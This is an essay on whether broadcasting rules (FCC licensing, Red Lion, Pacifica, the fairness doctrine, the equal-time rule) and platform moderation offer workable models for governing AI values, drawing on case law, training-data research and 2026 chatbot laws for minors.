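# Where broadcasting and content moderation analogies break down for AI values

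## How broadcasters, platforms and AI models are governed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on AI models that answer questions, refuse some requests, give advice and weigh competing aims. AI values are the stable tendencies that determine how a model does these things. The developer, the company that trains a model and decides how it should behave, largely sets these values. People disagree about whether governments, users or outside experts should also have a say.

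People who take up that dispute often borrow from the regulation of radio and television and the moderation of posts on social platforms. The comparison appeals because both older fields deal with private companies whose decisions affect what a large public hears about politics. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) starts from the observation that AI companies face complaints of political bias much like those social media companies faced over how they ranked posts. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) draw on their work on the board that reviews moderation decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook. They want AI companies to consult outside experts and give users a way to object to harmful answers. How well these lessons apply to AI depends on how stations, platforms and models operate.

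### A station and its licence

In the United States, a station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting. A licence lasts up to eight years, and in exchange the station must serve the "public interest, convenience and necessity". This mostly means airing programmes that respond to the needs of the local community, according to the FCC's manual for viewers and listeners, *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019). The FCC licenses individual stations, including those owned by networks such as CBS or Fox, but not the networks themselves. The station's managers choose what to air. Nobody except candidates for office has a right to appear, and federal law forbids the FCC to censor.

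The FCC can, however, review what a station has already aired. Stations may not broadcast indecent material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. or deliberately falsify news, and they must disclose when someone has paid for an item. The agency can fine a station for breaking such rules and count past violations against it when its licence comes up for renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025). These powers give the agency considerable leverage. In April 2026 it ordered Disney and its network ABC to file early for renewal of all their station licences, and the FCC (2026) cited that order a month later when it reminded all broadcasters of their duties. A federal judge has since barred the agency from pursuing the early-renewal proceedings against ABC, according to the Vermont Association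 of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC*.

### A platform and its users' posts

A platform such as Facebook or YouTube needs no broadcast licence, and its users post most of its content. Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove, label, rank or leave up. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, defines it more exactly as activities, automated or not, that aim to detect, identify and address user-provided content that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The measures range from demoting a post or cutting off its income to removing it and suspending the account.

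Moderators do most of this after publication, and the law largely assumes this. Under the European act, a company that hosts an illegal post is not liable for it if the company doesn't know about the post and acts quickly once it finds out. Governments may not require companies to monitor everything that users upload. Section 230, a US statute, gives online services broader protection from liability for information that someone else provided. Platforms still write long rulebooks. Carozza and Nossel count roughly 80 pages in Meta's.

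### A model and its training

An AI developer builds a system that writes, whereas a broadcaster fills a schedule and a platform sorts posts. The system is built in stages. According to Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in the pre-training stage the model processes large amounts of text cut into short chunks and learns to predict which word is likely to come next. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its responses. People influence even this stage, because they choose the text.

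Post-training then shapes the text predictor into an assistant with chosen behaviour. The developer usually begins by training the model to imitate example conversations. People or other models then mark which of two replies is better, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Some developers add a round that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Developers can also use behaviour specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave, at this stage. Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude in training.

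Two further controls do not change the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and the developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. An output filter is separate software that checks an answer and may block it before the user sees it. The filter most resembles moderation because it checks text that has already been written.

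None of these stages has a neutral setting. A model fresh from pre-training makes a poor assistant, and nobody can turn it into a good one without deciding what a good answer looks like. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), made this point in a filing with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. They were arguing against a government policy, but the technical claim is true regardless of whether the policy is a good one.

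Researchers disagree about which stage of training gives a model its political leanings. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open model families and found between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' answers (0.88). Most of the models already expressed these positions before post-training. A correlation across eight issues fits the common assumption that the data caused the answers, but cannot prove it.

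Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about a different subject. They gave seven small open models short stories of conflict between two countries and made each model pick the side that had acted more justifiably, before and after post-training. Six of the seven were close to neutral before it. After post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China at odds of about 18 to one. In six of the seven model families, the shift matched where the maker was based, towards China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones, although chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent accept that the models may have had leanings before post-training that the test did not detect.

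Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, offer a possible way to reconcile these results. They followed one open model, Olmo 3, through every stage of its training and asked it to make arbitrary choices. Asked for a random popular butterfly, a version from partway through post-training named the monarch every time, and in 93% of cases when the question was placed in an everyday scenario. Asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of tries, but in 13% once the scenario changed. Preferences that persisted across scenarios, like the one for the monarch, were mostly present after pre-training, covering 9.8% of questions then and 12.6% at the end of training. Preferences that depended on the wording grew from 8.0% to 38.9% over the same period. These choices are not political, so the evidence is only suggestive, but pre-training and post-training probably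 both matter, in proportions that vary by topic.

### One question on three routes

Ceron and colleagues gave their models statements from European voting-advice websites, including one that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. Suppose this becomes an election issue.

A television producer books two guests to debate an issue on the evening programme. Everyone who tunes in sees the same half hour. Viewers who find it slanted can complain to the station, which has to answer for its choice of guests.

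On a platform, a father posts a video calling the plan a waste of money. The company that runs the platform had no part in making the video. Its software may show the video to a million people or a few dozen, and its moderators may remove it if it breaks a rule. Other users can reply to the video or report it.

A mother, meanwhile, asks a chatbot whether she should support the plan. The model writes a new answer for her, which might set out costs and benefits, lean towards yes, or decline to take a side. Another user, who has mentioned that he runs a small firm and worries about tax, may get a different emphasis. Neither user sees the other's answer, and nobody at the developer has read either one. It also takes some work to establish a model's position. Ceron and colleagues put each statement to a model in 72 versions and drew 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per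 statement, before assigning the model a position.

### Five differences

The mother's conversation is private and one-to-one. European law defines an online platform partly as a service that disseminates information to the public, meaning to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". Oversight of both broadcasting and platforms depends on those third parties. The FCC asks people who complain about indecency for the date, the time, the station and what was said. When a European authority orders a company to act against an illegal post, it must give enough detail to locate the post, such as a web address. An answer in a private chat has no broadcast time or public address. The user can save it and the developer may keep a log, but a journalist or a rival candidate will not come across it by chance.

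Platforms personalize each user's feed, but a given post reads the same for everyone, whereas a model's text can itself change from user to user. Bladon and Bent found that Mistral, a French-made model, leaned against France by about four to one when asked in English and slightly towards it when asked in French. The size of that swing is doubtful, because in English the model gave little weight to either of the permitted answers. Still, a rule that requires balance in "the programme" is hard to apply if each member of the audience receives a different one.

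Broadcasting differs from platforms and AI models because it relies on scarce spectrum. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the government gives the frequency to one applicant and excludes the rest. The FCC presents the duty to serve the public interest as a condition of that privilege, and accepts that newspapers and online streamers do not have this duty. Multiple platforms or AI models can operate at the same time without such interference.

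The fourth difference is timing. An editor can read a script and a moderator can look at a post, but a developer largely fixes a model's values before it produces any output, by shaping general tendencies for questions nobody has asked yet. Blocking one bad answer about childcare leaves its cause in place, and retraining to remove the cause may alter answers on other subjects. System prompts and filters act later, but they also have to work on conversations that their authors cannot foresee.

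Finally, the developer is the closest thing to an author of what a chatbot says. Carozza and Nossel write that moderation deals mainly with what users may post, while disputes over chatbots concern what the company's system tells the user. They add that legal experts largely expect Section 230 not to protect chatbots. The developer is an author only in a loose sense, since no employee chose the words and the user's prompt helped shape them. In this respect, a developer is still more like a television station, which also answers for what it broadcasts, than like a platform, so a rule from one field can apply to AI models where a rule from the other does not.

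### When an analogy carries a rule across

People who argue by analogy infer that a rule that works well for one thing will also work for another because the two are alike in some way. But the likeness may have nothing to do with why the rule works. The rule carries over only if the reason for it is also present in the new setting, so testing the argument means identifying that reason and checking whether it applies there.

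Stations must disclose paid items, evidently because viewers cannot tell them from items the producer chose on merit. If a chain of nurseries paid a developer to have its name come up whenever parents asked a chatbot about childcare, a parent reading the answer could not see the payment either. The case for disclosure therefore carries over, even though the chat uses no broadcast frequency and has an audience of one. If the reason for the duty had been that airtime is scarce, it would not have justified applying the same rule to a chatbot.

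### What the state may not impose and a developer may still adopt

Much of the American law on broadcasters and platforms concerns the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. In a 2019 decision quoted by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Supreme Court wrote that it "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". The three groups ask readers to imagine a federal agency ordering newspapers to correct an ideological slant or print a prominent disclaimer. They expect everyone to find that outrageous, and they are probably right. But plenty of newspapers tell their reporters to seek comment from the other side, and this raises no constitutional problem because the editors made the rule themselves.

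A law requiring every model to give both sides equal space would face a serious First Amendment challenge, but a developer could write the same requirement into its own behaviour specification. When a court strikes down a rule, it decides whether the state may impose it, not whether the rule is a good one. Likewise, the FCC's lawful power to demand something of a station doesn't show that a developer would be wise to copy it.

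The boundary is less clear than this suggests. Courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as protected speech. Government also keeps real powers over AI companies, and the three groups accept several of them, including action against false claims about a product and perhaps compulsory disclosure of system prompts. The boundary is also different in the European Union, which requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks their services pose to elections and civic debate, act against those risks, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance.

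## Red Lion and Pacifica: whether AI revives the scarcity and pervasiveness arguments

The First Amendment lets the US government regulate a radio station's speech in ways it could not regulate a newspaper's. Courts have relied on two arguments for this. The scarcity rationale is that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one, and the pervasiveness rationale is that broadcasts enter the home uninvited and reach children easily. If either argument applied to AI models, the government would have much more room to influence AI values.

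### A radio preacher and a right of reply

On November 27, 1964, the Pennsylvania station WGCB carried a 15-minute broadcast by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. He attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. Hargis told listeners that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had then worked for a publication with Communist ties. Cook asked for free airtime to answer. The station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time even if he would not pay. The FCC based its order on the fairness doctrine, which then required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them.

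Broadcasters argued that the First Amendment let them use their frequencies as they liked and exclude whomever they liked. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this without a dissent in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Justice Byron White's opinion starts from the physical limits of radio. Half the country could publish while the other half read, but two stations on one frequency drown each other out. Before Congress stepped in during 1927, anyone could transmit on any frequency at any power, and the result was chaos. If 100 people want to broadcast on ten frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away, and the ten who get licences have no better constitutional claim than the rest. White reasoned that because the government could have made all of them take turns on the air, it could also take the milder step of making a licence holder give some time to a person attacked on its station.

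The broadcasters also argued that better technology had ended the shortage. The figures in the opinion are mixed. In the 100 largest markets, stations were using or had claimed all 264 commercial channels in the older VHF band, but 84 of the 297 in the newer UHF band were free. White answered that aircraft, police and many others were competing for the same spectrum, and that established stations owed much of their head start to the government, which had picked them over their rivals. In a footnote he left open whether an economic shortage of stations, without a physical one, would justify the same rules. Anyone who wants to apply *Red Lion* to AI has to argue that it would.

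### The same duty for a newspaper

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature. Tornillo demanded that the paper print his replies word for word. A 1913 Florida law made it a crime for a newspaper that had attacked a candidate to refuse the candidate a free reply in an equally conspicuous place and the same kind of type, as long as the reply took up no more space than the attack.

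Tornillo's lawyers based their case on concentration. They argued that when the states ratified the First Amendment in 1791, starting a newspaper was cheap, and people with unpopular views could find a printer. By the 1970s, chains owned nearly half of the country's dailies, and papers competed effectively in only 4% of large cities. Syndicated columnists gave readers everywhere much the same opinions, and the cost of starting a rival paper made it almost impossible. Much of this argument could be made about AI companies today.

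In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law, though it accepted that there might be a good deal of truth in the argument. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that ordering an editor to print something is a command in the same sense as forbidding it. Because replies cost money and take up space, he reasoned, editors might avoid controversy, and readers would get less political coverage. Broadcasters had made the same prediction in *Red Lion* five years earlier, and White had called it speculative. Burger added that the law would fail even if a reply cost nothing, because it intruded on the work of editors. His opinion does not mention *Red Lion*.

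Signal interference best explains the different results. The price of a printing press keeps people out of publishing, but a second newspaper in Miami does not stop anyone from reading the *Herald*, and no official ever had to choose the *Herald* over other applicants. In radio, the government had already chosen who could speak, and it attached the duty to share to that choice.

The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1959 that the scarcity argument fails even for radio. Almost everything people want is scarce, and in most cases nobody concludes that the government must choose who gets it. He imagines a field on which one person plants a crop, another builds a house over the crop, and a third tears down the house to park cars (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase*, 2023). The chaos would come from a lack of property rights, and it would end once somebody owned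 the field and others had to pay to use it. Coase thought the same would work for frequencies. Policy experts mocked the idea, and the FCC did not start auctioning spectrum licences until July 1994.

Coase seems right that interference shows only the need for clear rights to each frequency, not for an agency that picks the speakers and supervises what they say. But the Supreme Court has never abandoned the scarcity rationale, so in law it still supports broadcast regulation. Anyone who extends it to a new technology relies on an argument that was contested from the start.

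### Cable and the limits of the scarcity argument

A 1992 law required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, which could take up to a third of the channels on larger systems. Congress had found that cable companies competed with those stations for advertising and so had a reason to drop them. When cable companies sued, the government argued that *Red Lion* was really based on how badly the broadcast market worked, rather than on the physical limits of the spectrum, and that the cable market worked badly too.

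In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court rejected that reading. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the special treatment of broadcasting rests on its physical limits, not the economics of its market. He added that merely asserting a failure in a market for speech does not lower the protection speakers receive. This largely answers the question White had left in his footnote.

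The Court still applied only an intermediate test to the carriage rules, under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. One reason was that the rules covered every local station regardless of what it aired. Another was that a cable operator controls the wire into the home and, as Kennedy pointed out, can silence a competing speaker "with a mere flick of the switch", while a newspaper with a local monopoly can't stop anyone from delivering a different paper. The Court sent the case back for more evidence. Five justices upheld the rules in 1997, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site.

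That same year, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Court found that the internet was far from scarce. The government itself had estimated that as many as 40 million people were online and expected 200 million by 1999, and any of them could publish to the rest at little cost.

### The case that AI is scarce

The argument for reviving scarcity is better than these precedents make it look. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, because the chips, data centres and electricity cost so much. Hundreds of millions of people now ask a handful of assistants questions they would once have spread across newspapers, libraries and friends. Each assistant answers from one set of trained tendencies, so a single decision about post-training can alter a vast number of conversations. A citizen who dislikes the result can't train a rival model. Because the conversations are private,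 she also has no audience to reply to and can't see what other people are told, whereas Tornillo could at least read what the *Herald* had printed about him.

Falling prices weaken this case, though less than they first appear to. A given level of ability gets cheaper to use as newer models come out, but building the best model can still cost more than all but a few companies can afford. However, a mother who asks a chatbot about a childcare plan does not need the best model. For everyday political questions, the relevant supply is the larger set of models that are good enough.

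Some models come from China, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose weights anyone can download. A company can retrain such a model rather than accept the values its developer chose. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few American firms hold all the usable models. But retraining takes skill and money, and most people will use whatever assistant they are given. More suppliers may also just bring a different slant, as Qwen's shift towards China in Bladon and Bent's test suggests.

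The government could itself reduce the supply of AI models. If Congress banned Chinese models, the remaining developers would owe part of their position to the government, and White's point about stations that the government had given a head start would begin to apply to them.

### Different problems, different remedies

Even if only two developers survived, as pessimists predict, their models would not interfere with each other the way two stations on the same frequency do. Chips are scarce in the same way as the field in Coase's example, but factories can make more chips. The remaining problem would be market concentration, which is serious but calls for different remedies.

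When a resource is physically scarce, as radio frequencies are, somebody has to assign rights to it. The government can do this by choosing licence holders and attaching duties, as it did for stations, or by auctioning the rights, as Coase proposed. Market concentration doesn't require anyone to assign rights, and the natural response to it is to make room for more suppliers and make it easier to leave the existing ones. Competition law can do some of this, and the Supreme Court held in 1945 that the First Amendment does not exempt the press from it. Governments could also pay for open models or require companies to let users take their chat history to a competitor. In *Tornillo*, Burger cited the legal scholar Thomas Emerson, who thought a limited right of access to the press could work but preferred encouraging more outlets to making a few outlets represent everybody.

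*Turner* adds a remedy for bottlenecks. An ordinary chatbot is not a bottleneck, since its user can open a competitor's in another tab. A phone maker that built in one assistant and blocked all others would be much closer to a cable company that can block channels from reaching its subscribers. A law could require the phone maker to let customers install a different assistant. Like the cable rules, it would be content-neutral, so no official would have to decide what any model should say about childcare.

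More competition may not produce a wider range of values. All three open model families that Ceron and colleagues sampled had been trained on more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and competitors who draw on similar data could end up with similar leanings. Developers therefore have a reason to take even-handedness seriously in their own behaviour specifications. A company whose model answers millions of people should probably hold itself to a stricter standard than a small magazine would. After *Tornillo* and *Turner*, though, its size alone does not give the state the power to set that standard.

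### Seven words on an afternoon in New York

At about 2 p.m. on October 30, 1973, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played "Filthy Words", a 12-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin lists the words that nobody could say on the air and repeats them at length. A man who heard it while driving with his young son complained to the FCC a few weeks later. Pacifica replied that it had warned listeners just before the broadcast and knew of no other complaint. The FCC ruled that the broadcast was indecent but imposed no formal penalty, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account. It put the ruling in the station's file, where it could count against Pacifica if more complaints arrived.

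The Court upheld the FCC 5–4 in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that broadcasts reach people in their own homes, where they have the strongest claim to be left alone. Because listeners constantly tune in and out, a warning can't protect them all. He compared switching off the radio after hearing indecent language to running away after the first blow of an assault. He added that radio reaches even children too young to read, whereas a bookshop can refuse to sell to children.

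Stevens kept the ruling narrow. The time of day mattered, and the FCC had wanted to move such language to hours when children were unlikely to be listening rather than ban it. He noted that the case did not involve a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, he wrote that the First Amendment might have protected the monologue if the FCC had objected to its political content. So even a full revival of *Pacifica* would be a poor basis for regulating a model's politics.

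The government relied on *Pacifica* to defend a law Congress had passed to keep indecent material from minors online, and lost in *Reno*. Justice Stevens, who wrote both opinions, accepted the trial court's finding that internet users seldom come across such material by accident, because they have to take a series of steps to reach it. He cited an earlier case about recorded sex lines, in which the Court had observed that placing a telephone call differs from "turning on a radio and being taken by surprise".

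### Who starts the conversation

Someone who opens an app and types a question is far more like a person making a phone call than a driver listening to the radio. The user starts the exchange, and it is two-way, like a conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher. The pervasiveness rationale therefore mostly fails for adults.

The comparison with the telephone has a weakness, because people who dialled a sex line knew roughly what they would hear, whereas a girl who asks for homework help and drifts into talking about her loneliness does not know what the model will say next. The difference is larger for companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Some send unprompted messages, and one that arrives at eleven at night is closer to what worried Stevens, though the user installed the app and can usually turn off its notifications. A rule against unprompted messages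 to minors, or against sending them at night, would address this in the spirit of the FCC's order, which also concerned the timing of broadcasts and who might hear them.

The concern about children applies to chatbots better than the rest of the argument does, and in one respect it is stronger. Pacifica's broadcast drew a complaint because a father heard it with his son. Children often use chatbots alone, and a parent in the next room hears nothing. Children who can't read can also use chatbots that talk. But the feared harm is different. Stevens worried that a broadcast could enlarge a child's vocabulary "in an instant", whereas lawmakers worry about attachment to companion chatbots, which grows over weeks or months. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on a Colorado family whose daughter began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Although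 this sequence does not prove that the chatbots caused her death, it shows why a warning before the first message, or a ban on certain words, would not address what these parents fear.

### Laws on companion chatbots for minors

Lawmakers have mostly regulated chatbots without relying on the broadcasting cases. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit output. In June 2026 New York's legislature went further and passed S 9051, which would forbid companies to offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation,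 according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would likewise keep AI companions from minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported that, as of mid-June 2026, Congress had still left a gap for the states to fill. Later that month the House passed a package of online safety measures for children by a wide margin, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless". A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own, which cover chatbots and addictive design, according to Law360's *Senate Version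 Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

State lawmakers have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects that many of them copy age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media, where she thinks these tools worked badly. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her criticism of copied rules is fair, but a safeguard for minors needs some way to identify them. In California, an operator's duties to minors depend on what it knows, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 may not be protected. Checking everyone's age would catch more children, but adults would have to identify themselves before asking a private question. McQue found technology companies trying to write the state rules so that some of their key products would be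 exempt.

The Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). By six votes to three, it upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that a state may keep such material from children and that checking ages burdens adults only incidentally. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny. The decision built on the principle, accepted in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), that some sexual material is obscene for minors even if it is lawful for adults, and did not depend on scarce frequencies or on broadcasts intruding into the home.

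That principle probably covers an age check for a chatbot that produces pornography. It fits much less well with a companion chatbot that tells a lonely teenager it has missed her, because that message is not obscene for anyone. A court would have to accept another justification, such as the danger of dependence or self-harm, and would presumably ask for evidence of that danger.

A ban on companion chatbots that allowed no parental exception would also invite an objection the Court raised in *Reno*. The law in *Ginsberg* stopped shops from selling certain magazines to minors but let parents buy them for their children. The internet law in *Reno* applied even if a parent consented, and the Court counted that against it. Other bills leave more to families. The SAFE KIDS Act, sponsored by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, includes parental empowerment among its aims, according to Ripon Advance's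 *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A Senate bill from July 2026 would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported. Those prohibitions would set part of a model's values by law, but only for conversations with children and only against the harms the bill names.

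## The fairness doctrine and the equal-time rule applied to a chatbot

Fred Cook won his free airtime under the fairness doctrine, which the FCC enforced for almost four decades and then dropped. The equal-time rule, a separate law, still lets candidates claim equal time on a station that has put a rival on the air. The scarcity argument can't justify extending either rule to AI, but a developer could copy them into a behaviour specification, and people who want a chatbot to "give both sides" are asking for something similar.

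### Two duties and a complaint

Under the doctrine, which the FCC set out in a 1949 report, stations had to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. They had to give those views a reasonable opportunity to be heard, but not equal time or a place in the same programme. A station that attacked a proposed dam on Monday could air the case for it on Thursday, and its managers chose the speakers. Extra rules gave a right of reply to people whose character a station had attacked, as in Cook's case, and to candidates it had opposed in an editorial.

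The FCC relied on complaints to enforce the fairness doctrine rather than monitoring broadcasts for balance. A complainant had to name the station, the issue and the date, and give grounds for thinking that the station's programming as a whole had left out the other side. Few people could do that without listening for weeks. In its 1974 review of the doctrine, the FCC reported receiving about 2,400 fairness complaints in a year and passing only 94 to stations for a response. A station that lost usually just had to offer airtime.

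### How politicians used it

Even before the doctrine existed, officials had used vague duties against their critics. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) describes the case of Robert Shuler, a Methodist preacher whose Los Angeles station, KGEF, had about 600,000 regular listeners. His broadcasts helped force out a district attorney who was later convicted of taking a bribe. When KGEF's licence came up for renewal, the FCC's predecessor let Lloyd Nix, a former city prosecutor whom Shuler had also driven from office, question the witnesses. The agency then refused to renew the licence, partly because Shuler had stirred up "political distrust and civic discord". He would not have needed a licence to print the same attacks in a newspaper.

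Samples and Matzko also describe how both parties abused the fairness doctrine itself. The best-known episode dates from the Kennedy years, when supporters of a nuclear test ban treaty demanded that stations carrying right-wing commentators give them free time to reply. Bill Ruder, a former official in Kennedy's Commerce Department, later told Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, that the strategy was to harass those broadcasters until they found it too expensive to go on. Friendly published this account in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). He also found that a Democratic Party operative had helped Cook pursue the stations that carried Hargis.

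The fairness doctrine was neutral as written, and the FCC rejected most complaints. But answering even a weak complaint cost a small station money, so well-organized complainants could pressure the station without winning.

### Whether it kept controversy off the air

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the doctrine made stations avoid controversial subjects. It relied heavily on accounts from the stations themselves, which wanted the doctrine gone. Two years later it dropped the doctrine in a case about WTVH, a station in Syracuse, New York, that had run advertisements for a nuclear power plant without airing enough of the opposing view. Congress had just passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan had vetoed it.

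Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, compared radio station formats before and after the fairness doctrine's repeal. The share of AM stations with a news, talk or other informational format rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. It rose much less on FM. Hazlett and Sosa take the timing as evidence that the doctrine had suppressed such programming.

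AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM in those years and needed something else to air, and Rush Limbaugh's talk show went national in 1988. The doctrine probably discouraged some political talk, but the format counts can't show how much. They also don't show whether the listeners of any one station heard more than one side, and much of the new talk radio was openly partisan.

The doctrine's defenders could point to speech that the public would otherwise have missed. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, complained that a New York station ran cigarette advertisements without mentioning the health risks. The FCC agreed, and stations across the country had to give significant airtime to anti-smoking messages, which no advertiser would have paid for, until a ban on cigarette advertising took effect in 1971. In Jackson, Mississippi, the station WLBT had promoted segregation and kept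 its opponents off the air. It eventually lost its licence after a challenge by black residents and the United Church of Christ. Support for the doctrine also crossed party lines. Phyllis Schlafly, the conservative campaigner, wanted to keep it because she thought the networks would otherwise ignore people like her.

### Equal time for candidates

The equal-time rule comes from Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, so the FCC can't repeal it. A station that lets a legally qualified candidate use its facilities must offer an equal opportunity to any other candidate for the same office who asks. It doesn't have to invite the first candidate. According to mxdwn's coverage of a recent dispute, the station can also put rivals on a different show if the exposure is comparable.

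In 1959 the FCC ruled that stations showing ordinary news footage of Chicago's mayor had to give equal time to Lar Daly, a fringe candidate. Congress responded by exempting "bona fide" newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events. The exemption keeps the rule workable, but somebody has to decide which programmes are genuine. The FCC (2026) explains that a news interview programme should choose candidates for their newsworthiness, without aiming to help or hurt any of them, so officials have to judge the producer's motives.

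### The dispute over *The View*

In 2002, FCC staff decided that *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, qualified as a news interview programme, and the show has relied on that exemption from the equal-time rule ever since, according to Freedom Forum's *What Is the Equal Opportunities Rule?* (2026). On January 21, 2026, the FCC told broadcasters that talk shows were not "bona fide" news and had to offer equal time, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Cracks Down on Talk Shows Hosting Partisan Candidates* (2026). Programmes that wanted certainty could petition for a ruling.

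The notice soon affected James Talarico, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Texas. He appeared on *The View* on February 2. Later that month Stephen Colbert, who hosts a late-night show on CBS, said the network had told him not to air an interview with Talarico. CBS denied this. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where it drew more than 9.4 million views, according to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*. The equal-time rule does not cover YouTube. The FCC says the rule also does not apply to cable channels "or other forms of distribution", so it doesn't apply to chatbots.

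The FCC then investigated *The View* and directed ABC's Houston station to petition for a ruling. ABC's *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026), dated May 7, called that order unprecedented and argued that the 2002 exemption still stood. The FCC replied that the rule does not forbid any interview and only stops stations that use public spectrum from "unfairly putting their thumbs on the scale". More than 77,000 public comments followed. In July, ABC told the agency that the First Amendment does not let government "sit in an editor's chair" (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*). ABC also accused the FCC of ignoring conservative talk radio (Shepardson, 2026, *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting ‘The View’*).

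*'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) found that the show had by then cut its bookings of candidates. It hosted none in the months before the November elections, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). This is better evidence of a chilling effect than the complaints the FCC collected in 1985, because bookings can be counted. The equal-time rule, which was meant to get more candidates on the air, seems to have led the show to invite none, although the show was also under pressure from the review of ABC's licences.

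Judge Loren AliKhan halted that review on November 25, finding that ABC would probably be able to show that the FCC had retaliated against it for its speech. She counted 11 calls by President Trump in two years to take away ABC's licences over its editorial decisions. *Disney scores a court victory over the FCC in 1st Amendment lawsuit* (Terence, 2026) reports that she declined to forbid the FCC more broadly from threatening the network over content, and that the agency plans to appeal. Her order concerned the licences and did not decide whether *The View* counts as a news programme.

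### A question about one candidate's tax plan

Suppose two candidates for governor, Ortega and Lind, have rival tax plans. A man asks a chatbot what the flaws in Ortega's plan are and doesn't mention Lind.

A station's first duty under the fairness doctrine was to cover the issue. Since users choose a chatbot's subjects, whereas stations choose their own, the nearest equivalent is a duty to answer. A developer can check this by measuring the refusal rate, the share of a set of requests that the model declines. This part of the doctrine carries over well. A model can most easily avoid bias by declining every political question, just as a talk show can most easily comply with equal time by inviting no candidates, but the public learns less in both cases.

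The duty to air contrasting views is harder to apply to a chatbot. A station could meet it over a week of programmes because the same viewers might see several of them, but a chatbot user sees only their own answer. For the same reason, chatbots have no equivalent of complaints about a station's overall programming.

The equal-time rule applies when a candidate appears. Ortega has not appeared in this conversation, since neither her voice nor her picture is in it, and the model is talking about her much as a newspaper columnist might. The rule would fit better if a developer let her campaign run a chatbot that spoke as her, or sold it advertisements beside political answers. Lind should then be able to buy the same thing at the same price. A developer could apply this version without judging anyone's opinions, and would be wise to adopt it.

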